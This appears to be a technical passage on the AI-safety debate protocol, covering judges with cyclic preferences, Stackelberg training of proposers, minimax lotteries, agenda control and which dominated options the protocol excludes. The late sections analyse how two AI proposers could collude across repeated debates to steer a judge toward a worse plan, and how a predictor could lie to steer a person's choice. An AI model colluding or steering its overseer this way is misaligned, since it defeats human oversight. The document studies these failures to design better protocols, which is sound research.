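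This example breaks two conditions that voting theorists often impose, and *Split Cycle* notes that the Simpson–Kramer rule violates both. The first is that an option that loses to every other should not win. The second is that adding near copies of an option should not change whether that option or its copies win. Near copies are common when proposers write plans in ordinary language, since a plan can have thousands of slightly different versions. If the system outputs the winning answer, it avoids Bali here, because Bali cannot beat any first answer.

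The judge's gaps also raise the problem of how to measure a defeat when many verdicts are ties. Suppose x beats y in 50 of 100 verdicts and the other 50 are ties, while y beats z by 70 to 30. The first defeat has the larger margin (50 against 40), but the second has more winning votes (70 against 50). *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) compares versions of the rule based on each measure. Both versions select the Condorcet winner if there is one, but they can disagree otherwise. A comparison function that averages verdicts of 1, 0 and −1 uses margins, which make y's defeat by x worse than z's defeat by y, while counting winning votes would make it milder. A designer who reads ties as "cannot compare" should therefore check that margins are the measure they want.

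### Dominated replies and ties

D survives as a reply to B only because of a tie. Suppose the judge is monotone, so that improving an option on some criterion never worsens its result against any rival. If A dominates D, then C(A, x) is at least as large as C(D, x) for any first answer x, because changing D into A only improves it. The second proposer therefore always does at least as well by replying with A as with D. This holds even if the first answer was A, since repeating A earns a draw and replying with D loses.

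A dominated reply is therefore never strictly better than the option that dominates it, but it can be equally good. Binary verdicts make ties common because every winning reply earns the same reward. Graded verdicts can also produce ties if they only count the criteria each option wins. A and D both beat B on criteria 1 and 3 and lose on criterion 2, so their counts are the same even though A is better than D on all three. If the verdict also reflected how much better an option is on each criterion, A would beat B by more than D would, and the second proposer would have a reason to prefer A.

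A similar rule holds for first answers when verdicts are graded. Anything that beats A beats D by at least as much, so A's worst defeat is never larger than D's. Their worst defeats can be equal if the judge thinks A is only slightly better than D and some third option beats both by the same larger amount.

### Leader and follower methods

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) train language models this way in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. The leader writes a response to a prompt. The follower sees the prompt and the response, and writes an alternative. A preference model then estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Training rewards the follower for beating the leader's response and the leader for writing responses that are hard to beat. A penalty keeps each close to its starting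 model.

Pásztor and colleagues illustrate the method with three groups who hold the rankings of Condorcet's three voters. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Without the penalties, the leader follows the Simpson–Kramer rule by naming A, whose worst defeat is the narrowest, and the follower replies with C.

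The leader gains nothing by randomizing here, because the follower sees its actual response. In many other Stackelberg games, the follower sees only the leader's strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a proof that a leader who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who sees your move before choosing can always beat you, but gains no advantage from knowing only that you will pick at random.

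Some leader-follower methods have no rival proposals. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, in which the language model is the leader and the reward model that scores it is the follower.

The preference model in Pásztor and colleagues' main experiment resembles the judge in the four-option example. It scores responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and its output is the share of these five criteria on which one response does better than the other. They compared every pair of 20 responses to each prompt and found cycles for 57% of the prompts. Some of these cycles may come from errors, since the models for the individual criteria matched human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time.

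The penalties affect how often the follower gives dominated replies. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives exact formulas for the equilibrium of such games. The follower's probability of replying y to x is proportional to its starting probability for y multiplied by exp(C(y, x)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. A and D do equally well against B, so the exponential factor is the same for both. If the starting model was twice as likely to reply D as A, the trained model is also twice as likely to do so.

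If every option in the four-option example is equally likely at the start and τ = 0.1 for both players, these formulas imply that D makes up only 0.05% of first answers but about 10% of replies. The leader names B about 20% of the time, and the follower replies to B with D almost half the time.

Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and used the preference model to compare the results. The leader was about even with a model trained by a simultaneous-move method, winning 50.3% of comparisons, and the follower beat its own leader 60.5% of the time. Seeing an earlier answer was not enough to produce this advantage. When a model trained with ordinary rewards was given the same instruction to improve its own answer, the new answer won only 40.3% of the time.

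In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won 44.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, and the leader won 35.0%. But the follower was worse at following instructions, which many users care about. On IFEval, which tests this with instructions that a program can check, its accuracy was 61.9% and the leader's was 71.7%. Training may not be the cause of the gap, because the starting model's accuracy had already dropped from 67.5% to 59.9% when it took the follower's role. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt lowers accuracy.

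Formenti and colleagues compared similar models on 500 new prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. In 54.9% of judgments, it preferred the leader to the model trained with simultaneous moves. However, a different leader, trained only to write responses that several preference models agree on, did just as well. The first leader's success may therefore have little to do with minimising its worst defeat.

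Formenti and colleagues also found a scoring rule that makes the follower useless. If the follower earns points for making the preference models' average rating as uncertain as possible, its best reply is always to copy the leader, because the models rate identical responses at exactly 50%. In the debate game, copying is the best reply only if no other response beats the leader's.

### Knockouts and control of the agenda

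A follower can also reply to its own reply. Pásztor and colleagues suggest this for users who reject an answer and ask for another. In a three-way cycle with equal groups, three answers produced this way always include the user's favourite, while three independent random draws include it 70% of the time. In the four-option example, a chain that starts at A goes to C, then B, then A or D. A user who sees the whole list can still go back to A, but a system that outputs only the last answer may output D.

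Such a chain works like a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares the first two options, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. If the judge has a Condorcet winner, it wins from any position because it beats every other option. In a cycle, the winner depends on the order. The four options can enter in twelve orders, if swapping the first two does not count. C wins in five of them, A and B in three each, and D in one. D wins only in the order A, C, B, D, the same series that misled the judge earlier, because C eliminates A before D enters.

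*Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) lists as a paradox that a knockout can eliminate an option every voter prefers to the winner. With a monotone judge and no ties, this requires at least four options. Call the eliminated option A and the winner D. Some option C must eliminate A. D cannot beat C, because A would then beat C as well. So a fourth option, B, has to eliminate C and then lose to D.

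*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives an efficient method for finding an order that makes a chosen option win, if such an order exists and everyone votes sincerely. An organiser who wants D to win can use it instead of trying every order.

With more options, an organiser may be able to reach almost any outcome. The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on policies that differ along two or more dimensions, such as tax and spending. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he assumed that each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closer to it. He showed that, unless some policy is unbeaten, which is rare, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. McKelvey's *General Conditions for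 Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

Three votes can be enough, as in an example where a judge's three criteria take the place of the voters. The ideal plans for the criteria lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the judge prefers whichever of two plans is closer to the ideal on two of the three criteria. The table starts with the plan at the centre and gives each plan's distance from the three ideals.

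| Plan | Distance from ideal 1 | Distance from ideal 2 | Distance from ideal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After one vote | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After two votes | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| After three votes | 1.15 | 1.53 | 2.08 |

Each new plan is closer to the ideal on two criteria, but by too little to show at two decimal places, and much further away on the third. After three votes, the plan is worse than the original on every criterion. The numbers come from making each plan almost the mirror image of the one before it across a side of the triangle. Binary verdicts and counts of criteria don't reflect the size of these gains and losses, but a judge who weighed them would reject the first step.

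Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that an organiser needs to know everyone's preferences and needs voters to act on the smallest differences. The path may also be impractically long. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the yolk is small, any path that leads far from the centre takes many steps or swings wildly back and forth. The triangle above has a large yolk, which is why three steps are enough.

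Putting the current plan last also limits the organiser, because the winner must then be the current plan or an option that beats it. If A is the current plan in the four-option example, only A or C can win.

A judge who looks ahead is harder to steer to a bad outcome if the order of proposals is fixed in advance. With the order A, C, B, D, such a judge would keep C. Osborne (2025) reports more generally, in *Sequential pairwise voting*, that if strategic voters eliminate options one after another, no equilibrium outcome is dominated. Other series of two-way votes do not guarantee this. In Gustafsson's order of offers, where accepting any offer ends the series, looking ahead led the judge to D.

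Looking ahead also fails if the organiser can choose each new option as the votes proceed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, with finitely many options and enough rounds, such an organiser always gets its favourite if every other option has an alternative that both the organiser and a majority prefer. In the four-option example, an organiser who ranks the options D, B, C, A meets this condition. It can offer C against A, B against C, and D against B. Three rounds are enough to reach D even if the judge foresees everything.

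In a debate with repeated proposals, the proposers would introduce the new options. A proposer that cares only about winning has no preferred plan and might reach D only by accident. One that also cares which plan the judge adopts could deliberately lead the judge to D, which is another reason for Christiano's condition that both sides care far more about winning than about which plan is adopted.

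### Removing the second proposer's advantage

Irving and colleagues expected that moving first or second might matter, and their three remedies have different effects on proposals.

Holding two debates with the roles reversed is fair to the proposers, but with binary verdicts and no Condorcet winner, each loses when it goes first and wins when it goes second. The score is 1–1 whatever the first answers were, so they remain arbitrary. Irving and colleagues would have the judge look at both debates and decide which side did better overall. That could help, because the judge can notice that D lost on every criterion and A on only two, but the judge also has to take in twice as much information.

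A handicap works if the judge gives graded verdicts. In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points to offset the advantage of moving first. In the debate game, the first proposer would get the extra points. With a handicap of 0.5 in the four-option example, A, B and C win as first answers against any reply, but D still loses to A, so the first proposer has a reason to avoid D even if only winning counts. The handicap has to be between 1/3 and 1 in this example, because every first answer could lose with a smaller one and would win with a larger one. The right value depends on the size of the worst defeats, which varies from question to question. Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask people for scores fine enough for a handicap. They suggest that noisy win-or-lose verdicts could replace the scores if the noise is large relative to the advantage.

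Their remaining suggestion is for both sides to move at the same time. Neither proposer can then tailor its option to the other's, so the second-mover advantage disappears. In a cycle, however, any predictable proposal still loses to an opponent who has learned to expect it, so the proposers have to choose at random. Irving and colleagues warn that this game may be noisier or harder to learn.

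## Proposals made at the same time

If each proposer must commit to an option before seeing the other's, debate is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors. Both choose from the same options and face the same judge, so the game is symmetric as well as zero-sum. A strategy is a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option, and each proposer tries to maximise its average payoff. This again assumes that the judge already knows the relevant facts, so arguments do not change C.

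### Why an equilibrium exists

The mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves in 1928. Suppose one player must announce its lottery over moves, and the other can reply knowing the lottery but not the move it will produce. By the theorem, announcing first does not disadvantage a player who picks the right lottery.

In the debate game, the player who replies can always draw by copying the announced lottery, because both sides then have the same chances. The theorem implies that the player who announces first can also secure a draw on average. So there is a lottery, the minimax lottery, that no option beats on average. Its probabilities p(x) satisfy Σ p(x)·C(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives the same proof in two lines of algebra.

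When both proposers use a minimax lottery, neither gains by switching, so they are in equilibrium and each receives zero on average. Neither can guarantee more than zero, because the other could then guarantee the same amount and the two payoffs would not sum to zero. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes the lottery as having at least an even chance against any option.

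The theorem needs a finite number of options. If the judge always preferred the plan that promised more money, and proposers could promise any sum, every lottery would lose to some larger promise. Limiting the length of proposals rules this out.

A lottery that always names the same option is minimax only if nothing beats that option, so the proposers have to randomize when every option loses to some other. When the judge has a Condorcet winner, any lottery that sometimes names another option loses to that winner on average, so both proposers always name the winner. Simultaneous proposals then give the same result as proposals made in turn.

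Simultaneous proposals also settle which answer the system should output. With proposals in turn, the first answer and the winning answer could differ. In the simultaneous equilibrium, every option the proposers ever name wins exactly half its contests against the lottery, counting a tie as half a win. If one did worse, the lottery would win less than half its contests against itself, which is impossible. If C measures how often each option wins, it follows that each option is the winning answer exactly as often as a single proposer names it.

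### Christiano's argument and his caveat

Christiano arrived at this game in *Optimizing with comparisons* while looking for a way to rate an AI system's actions. Scores seemed hard to get right because they have to be very consistent with one another, yet also reflect slight differences in quality so that the system has an incentive to make small improvements. Noise in separate scores also adds error that a direct comparison avoids. Only an evaluator with unlimited time could list the possible actions and work out what the system was capable of. Christiano had earlier proposed letting a critic make a counterproposal to each action, and he regarded comparisons as a simpler version of that idea.

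If the judge has a score V for each option, the comparison function can be C(x, y) = V(x) − V(y). The option with the highest score is then the Condorcet winner, and both proposers name it. Maximising a score is therefore a special case of finding the equilibrium, which still exists when no score fits the comparisons. For this reason, Christiano thought the equilibrium was a very natural generalisation. The approach is also attractive in practice because developers can use the methods that train programs to play two-player games.

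He concluded that, if preferences are given as comparisons, the minimax equilibrium is the only solution that might be sensible, though it may not be sensible either. He was fairly content with it because no alternative reliably outperforms an option the equilibrium includes.

The Simpson–Kramer rule also needs only comparisons, so the lottery is not unique in this, but it avoids some of that rule's mistakes. In the holiday example with three Alaska itineraries, the first of two proposers named Bali, although the judge preferred all three itineraries. Simultaneous proposers name each itinerary a third of the time and never name Bali, which would lose to this lottery by 0.2.

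The lottery's guarantee still applies only to the judge's verdicts, not to the quality of the options. If a judge always prefers the more flattering plan, the most flattering plan is a Condorcet winner, so both proposers will name it.

Even when people compare options honestly, a rule that uses only their comparisons can lose much of the value of the best option. In a survey in SIGecom Exchanges (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a result on this loss by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang. Each person values every option between 0 and 1 and compares options according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The higher the parameter η, the more reliably people pick the option they value more. When η is large, the best option can be worth up to about η/2 times as much to the average person as the minimax lottery. If that approximation held at η = 10, the lottery could deliver as little as a fifth of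 the best option's value. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. Fitting a single score and maximising it has a worst-case ratio of at least about η, which is twice as bad.

### The formula for three options

Suppose A beats B by r, B beats C by s, and C beats A by t. Call the probabilities of the three options a, b and c.

The lottery has to include all three. Suppose it left out A. If it sometimes named C, B would beat it on average, and if it always named B, A would beat it. The same reasoning applies to B and C. Since the lottery names all three options, each must break even against it:

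- A: r·b − t·c = 0
- B: s·c − r·a = 0
- C: t·a − s·b = 0

These equations hold when a, b and c are in the ratio s to t to r. The probabilities are therefore

- A: s / (r + s + t)
- B: t / (r + s + t)
- C: r / (r + s + t)

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Brandt gives an example in which a always beats b, b beats c two times in three, and c beats a five times in six. The margins are 1, 1/3 and 2/3, so the formula gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, as Brandt also finds. For Pásztor and colleagues' three groups, where a leader would always name A, the formula gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

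The next table uses r = 0.6 and s = t = 0.2.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Probability, graded verdicts | Probability, binary verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B by 0.6 | C by 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| B | C by 0.2 | A by 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| C | A by 0.2 | B by 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

C is the most likely proposal, although A has the biggest win. A's win over B makes B risky to name, so the proposers rarely name it. C is then fairly safe, because only B beats it. A and B have the same probability even though A beats B easily, so an option's probability is not a measure of its quality.

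### What binary verdicts leave out

Binary verdicts set all three margins to 1, which gives each option a probability of one third. Whether this loses anything important depends on where the margins come from.

Consider a panel of five judges with these rankings, from best to worst:

- two judges: A, B, C
- two judges: C, A, B
- one judge: B, C, A

Four of the five judges prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A, so the margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If one judge, picked at random, decides each debate, the proposers' average payoffs are these margins, and in equilibrium each proposer chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If all five judges vote with the same opinions and the majority decides, the option most judges prefer always wins. The winner's payoff is then the same in all three matchups, and the equilibrium probabilities are one third each.

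Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, also in SIGecom Exchanges, work through the same panel with the options relabelled. They describe two gamblers who each bet on a candidate and ask a random voter to choose between the two candidates. They note that replacing the random voter with a majority vote gives a different lottery.

Neither lottery is safe in the other game. If the proposers name each option a third of the time and a random judge decides, an opponent who always names A wins about 57% of debates. If they use 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and the majority decides, an opponent who always names B wins 70%. (Both figures are simple calculations, with ties counted as half-wins.)

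Christiano thought the equilibrium was fine for most purposes even when C is always 1 or −1. Binary verdicts have an advantage if the judge cannot give meaningful scores, since the size of a meaningless score would otherwise change the lottery. But there is good reason to keep margins when they measure how many judges agree, or how often one judge gives the same answer, because a 51% majority and a unanimous one count the same in a binary verdict.

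The scale of graded verdicts doesn't matter, because the formula uses only the ratios of the margins. Averaging over both speaking orders makes a biased judge's preferences look weaker than they are. The lottery stays the same if averaging shrinks all the margins by the same factor, but changes if the bias is stronger for some pairs than for others.

### The four-option example

In the four-option example, A, B and C form a cycle in which each wins by 1/3, so without D the formula gives each a probability of one third. To check that this remains an equilibrium when D is available, it is enough to see how D does against the lottery:

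| D's opponent | Probability | Graded verdict for D | Binary verdict for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Average | | −1/3 | −1/3 |

D loses to a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C by 1/3 on average under either kind of verdict, so neither proposer has a reason to name it. No other equilibrium lottery includes D either. An equilibrium lottery must at least draw against the equal-chance lottery. No proposal beats the equal-chance lottery on average, and D loses to it, so a lottery that gave D any probability would also lose to it.

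When proposals were made in turn and verdicts were binary, the first proposer had no reason to avoid D, and the second could win by answering B with D. When proposals are made at the same time, D is never a good choice, because a proposer cannot know that its opponent will name B. Depending on the judge, other dominated options may still be good choices.

### Separate discoveries

Researchers in several fields have found the minimax lottery independently, which is why it has so many names. Émile Borel was studying symmetric zero-sum games in 1921, before von Neumann proved his theorem. In 1965, Germain Kreweras connected these games to voting in a short paper, mostly about Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings satisfies all of a few reasonable conditions. According to Charikar and colleagues in SIGecom Exchanges, Kreweras mentioned at the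 end that the intransitivity disappears if voters can choose among lotteries as well as single candidates.

Peter Fishburn studied the idea in detail in 1984, called the result a maximal lottery, and proved that one always exists. His definition covers both graded and binary verdicts because it allows different ways of weighting the size of a majority.

In 1993, the economists Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton studied the binary version. They focused on the lottery's support, the options it gives positive probability, and called it the bipartisan set, a name Roger Myerson had proposed. The name suits the debate game when the judge is an electorate, because the proposers are then like two parties choosing platforms to win a majority. For graded verdicts, the support is called the essential set.

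Dudík and colleagues arrived at the lottery through work in machine learning and named it the von Neumann winner. They studied a system that learns by choosing two actions and seeing which one wins. A search engine, for instance, can mix two rankings of documents and record which ranking's results the user clicks. Most earlier work assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, which is doubtful when users have different tastes.

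They also extended the idea from single actions to policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A von Neumann winner is then a lottery over policies that, averaged across situations, at least draws with every policy. A trained proposer is a policy, since it answers many questions. The average guarantee is weaker than an equilibrium on each question because, if the available policies are limited, a proposer could do badly on some questions and make up for it on others.

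Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, asked which conditions single out the lottery. They proved that only one reasonable method of turning voters' rankings into lotteries satisfies both of these:

- **Population-consistency.** If two groups of voters would each accept a certain lottery, the combined group accepts it too.
- **Composition-consistency.** Adding variants of one option does not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants share that option's probability as they would if voters were choosing only among them.

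That method is the minimax lottery with graded verdicts. "Reasonable" here means, among other things, that small changes in the voters' rankings don't abruptly change the accepted lotteries, and that the method nearly always gives a single answer. The proof assumes an infinite supply of possible options, and the result no longer holds if there are only three.

Graded verdicts meet the first condition, because an option that doesn't beat a lottery on average in either group can't beat it in a weighted average of the two. With binary verdicts, the condition can fail. Suppose the five-judge panel is combined with a second panel of the same size, in which B beats A by 0.2, A beats C by 0.6, and C beats B by 0.2. Each panel has a cycle, so under majority voting each accepts the lottery that gives every option a one-third chance. But in the combined panel A beats both B and C by 0.2, so the proposers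 always name A.

The second condition matters for debate because proposers can write many versions of the same plan. In the five-judge panel, suppose option C comes in two versions, which every judge ranks next to each other, and three judges prefer the first version. A and B keep their probabilities of 0.2, and the first version gets all of C's 0.6. Dudík and colleagues note that even identical copies can change the result when options are ranked by how often they beat a random rival or by how many rivals they beat. The lottery is protected only against versions that every judge ranks next to each other. Halpern and colleagues point out in SIGecom Exchanges that near copies can affect the lottery however close they are.

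Brandl and colleagues observe that the lottery satisfies both conditions even if voters' own preferences are not transitive, so it still satisfies them when individual panel members have cyclic preferences. But the conditions only cover how to combine verdicts, so satisfying them does not resolve Christiano's doubt about whether the verdicts are worth following.

### When the equilibrium is unique

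If verdicts are binary and different options never tie, there is exactly one minimax lottery. Brandt credits this result to two groups working independently, David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan in 1992 and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in 1993. Laffond and his co-authors later proved that the lottery is also unique when the margins come from an odd number of voters with strict rankings. The three criteria in the four-option example work like three voters, so the example's minimax lottery is unique with either kind of verdict.

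With an even number, ties can produce several equilibria. An example in SIGecom Exchanges has six voters:

- three voters: a, b, c
- two voters: b, c, a
- one voter: c, a, b

Here a beats b by 1/3, b beats c by 2/3, and a and c tie. Any lottery that picks a at least two thirds of the time and c otherwise is an equilibrium. At one extreme, both proposers always name a.

Any two of these lotteries draw, so the proposers don't care which they use, but the user may care whether the system ever outputs c. Such cases are extremely rare if the margins can take any value. They are more common when the judge often cannot compare options, because C is then exactly zero for many pairs.

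The lottery can be unstable even when it is unique. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries (2026)* uses the lottery to evaluate AI models and finds that small changes in the mix of users can change the lottery considerably.

The number of options in the lottery also varies. Brandt reports that if verdicts are random, the lottery includes half the options on average. More realistic preferences give smaller lotteries. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the average was below four. In simulations with 15 voters who prefer options close to their own position, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50. Proposers who can write any plan have far more than 50 options, so they should expect to mix more often than this, unless the judge is much more consistent than a panel of 15 such voters.

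### What the proposers have to want

All this assumes that a proposer cares only about the verdict. If a proposer also cares which option the judge adopts, the payoffs no longer sum to zero and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

In *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb study experts who care which action is taken. Two experts propose actions at the same time, and a client must hire one of them, who then has to carry out their own proposal. The best action for the client is a number that the client doesn't know. Each expert has a rough estimate of this number but wants the action to be higher or lower than the client does.

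Suppose two engineers estimate the right budget for a bridge, and each would like to spend a million more than the city would. The city knows this and takes the lower proposal. In the equilibrium that Ambrus and colleagues describe, each engineer proposes more than a million above their own estimate, even though the lower proposal wins. An engineer who wins learns that the other's proposal was higher, which suggests that the bridge needs more money than the winner had estimated. Each engineer allows for this in advance by asking for more.

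A bonus for winning reduces the exaggeration, which helps the client up to a point, but a larger bonus pushes the proposals too low. Ambrus and colleagues contrast their experts with politicians who only want office and so play a zero-sum game. In one such model, voters never gain from having a second candidate. A strong desire to win therefore simplifies the game but does not by itself improve the outcome.

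They also find that the client does better with two experts who have the same bias than with two who have opposite biases. With opposite biases, the client nearly always picks the less biased expert and makes little use of the other's information. This seems to count against debate, which relies on opposition, although the experts in their model cannot argue or expose mistakes in each other's proposals, and the client consistently prefers numbers close to the best one. The result is therefore a warning about proposers who care what the judge adopts, and is weaker evidence about opposition between proposers who only want to win.

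*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that zero-sum rewards can also remove a reason to steer the judge. In its setup, systems predict the results of each possible action, and a person takes the action with the best predicted results. The systems earn points for accuracy only on the action taken, because nobody sees what the other actions would have led to.

A single predictor then has a reason to lie. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, the first action leads to a good outcome half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The score is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. If the predictor is honest, the person takes the first action and the predictor scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that the first action leads to a good outcome only 20% of the time, the person takes the second, whose outcome is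 easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

Suppose there are two predictors, and each receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the person towards a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. Suppose also that one predictor makes the same false claim, the other is honest, and the person goes by the more favourable prediction for each action. The person still takes the first action, but the false prediction scores −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the dishonest predictor loses by about 0.22.

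Hudson proves that every equilibrium under this way of deciding leads to the action the person would most prefer if they knew the truth. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities and that the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

Someone with cyclic preferences may have no most preferred action, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that matters most here. But if the other predictor is honest, no lie can score higher than the truth on any action, so honesty is still an equilibrium however the person decides. This follows directly from the scoring rule and is not one of Hudson's theorems. There may also be dishonest equilibria.

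Hudson tested the idea on a small simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate overall, and the simulated user's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum training, both overall accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in a model that had already learned it.

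### Collusion

Two proposers who care only about winning cannot both gain by working together, since whatever one gains the other loses. Hudson calls an equilibrium strong if no group of players can change their strategies together so that some gain and none lose. Every equilibrium between two zero-sum proposers is therefore strong. With three or more proposers, two can work together to gain at the expense of a third.

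Collusion doesn't lower the proposers' payoffs either. If both always name D in the four-option example, each gets zero, as in the equilibrium. The only obstacle is that either proposer could win by switching to A, but a small shared interest in D can be enough to keep them from switching.

Suppose each proposer gains an extra k whenever the judge adopts D, and beating D with A is worth 1. In a single debate, both will stick to D only if k is at least 1. But suppose that after each debate there is a probability δ of another, and that if either proposer abandons D, both return to the minimax lottery, which is worth zero. Sticking to D is then worth k + δk + δ²k + … = k/(1 − δ), while switching to A is worth 1, so the arrangement holds if δ is at least 1 − k. With k = 0.01, a 99% chance of another debate is enough, or about a hundred debates on average.

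Christiano's condition that both sides care far more about winning than about the plan is therefore not enough if they also care about future debates. A proposer that cares only about the current debate has no reason to keep such a bargain unless k is at least 1. Changing opponents between debates also makes it harder to punish a proposer that breaks the bargain, but this won't help much if the new opponent is a copy of the old one. When one network plays both sides, both sides share any interest it has in a particular plan.

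## Which dominated options the protocol excludes

When proposers choose at the same time, neither names D in the four-option example. The same reasoning rules out any option that has a reliable improvement, whatever the judge's preferences. It does not rule out every dominated option, because the proposers respond to the judge's verdicts, which may not follow the criteria.

### Options with a reliable improvement

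Christiano's case for the equilibrium depends on the claim that if an option x is in the lottery's support, no other option y "reliably outperforms" it. He argues that for every y, there is some plausible option z against which x does better than y. The claim is almost exactly right if "plausible" means that the other proposer might name z.

The exact version is that if y beats x and does at least as well as x against every option in the support, the lottery gives x probability zero. The proof is short:

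1. Suppose the lottery did name x, with probability p(x). Every option in the support scores zero on average against the lottery, so x would too.
2. When the opponent names x, y scores C(y, x), which is positive, while x only draws. Against everything else in the support, y does at least as well as x.
3. So y's average score is higher than x's by at least p(x)·C(y, x), which puts it above zero.
4. No option scores above zero against a minimax lottery, so p(x) must be zero.

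In the four-option example, A and D get the same graded verdicts against B and against C, and A beats D, so the lottery never picks D.

The proof also works if y draws with x but does better than x against some other option in the support. Christiano's version can therefore fail only when x and y score the same against everything the proposers might name. He also claimed that x does better than y on average against the lottery. In fact, x does at least as well as y but not always better, because every option in the support averages zero against the lottery.

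### Covered options

Political scientists call options that lose out in this way "covered." In a 1980 study of majority votes without ties, Nicholas Miller wrote that one option covers another if it beats everything the other beats. If y covers x, then y must also beat x, because otherwise x would beat y and y would have to beat itself. The options that nothing covers form the uncovered set, which is never empty. *Split Cycle* traces the idea to Gillies's 1959 work on game theory and Fishburn's 1977 version for voting. The rule that Gustafsson discusses for choosing among all the options at once also discards the covered ones. The proof above shows that, with binary verdicts, simultaneous proposers never name a covered option either.

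*Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists ten definitions of covering that are equivalent when there are no ties but can differ when there are. Miller considers one that McKelvey published in 1986 the most authoritative. In that version, y covers x if y beats x, y beats everything that x beats, and everything that beats y also beats x.

The proof needs the last condition. Suppose y beats x, z beats y, and x and z tie. Since x beats nothing, y trivially beats everything that x beats. But a lottery that names x and z half the time each is minimax, because y beats x, loses to z and so averages zero against the lottery. The lottery can include x because x ties with z, while y loses to z. A designer who lets the judge declare ties should therefore use McKelvey's version to work out what the protocol excludes.

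Miller also reports McKelvey's observation that covering is closely related to weak dominance, where one strategy never does worse than another and sometimes does better. In many games, players in an equilibrium may still use weakly dominated strategies, because the opponent never makes the move against which those strategies do worse. In the debate game, however, the opponent could also name x if x were in the lottery, and x would then do worse than y, because y beats x and x only draws with itself.

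With graded verdicts, y must match x's margins as well as its wins to guarantee that x is excluded. Suppose y beats x and z by 0.2 each, while x beats z by 1. A fourth option, w, beats x and y by 0.2 each and loses to z by 0.2. If only wins count, y covers x. But the graded lottery picks w with probability 5/7, x and z with probability 1/7 each, and y with probability 0. It includes x because x beats z by such a large margin.

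### Judges who reward improvement

If the judge is monotone, the lottery gives every dominated option probability zero. When A dominates D on the criteria, a monotone judge prefers A to D, and A does at least as well as D against every other option, as it did among replies to a first answer. A therefore covers D in the judge's verdicts, and the lottery never selects a covered option.

A monotone judge can still have cyclic preferences. The judge in the four-option example has cyclic preferences but is monotone, because moving an option up on a criterion can only help it win comparisons. The result holds for both binary and graded verdicts, as long as the judge is monotone in the kind of verdict that determines the payoffs.

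Voting theory has the same result, with voters in place of criteria. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026), which studies how to divide items among people by majority vote, cites a proof that every uncovered option is Pareto-optimal. It also gives an example of an assignment that is Pareto-optimal but covered. The protocol can therefore exclude options that nothing dominates.

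If A and D trade places on criterion 2 in the four-option example, the order on that criterion becomes B, C, D, A. A then beats D by 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 0, and no option dominates D. Every comparison has the same winner as before, so with binary verdicts the proposers still never name D. With graded verdicts, D still loses to the lottery, but by 1/9 instead of 1/3.

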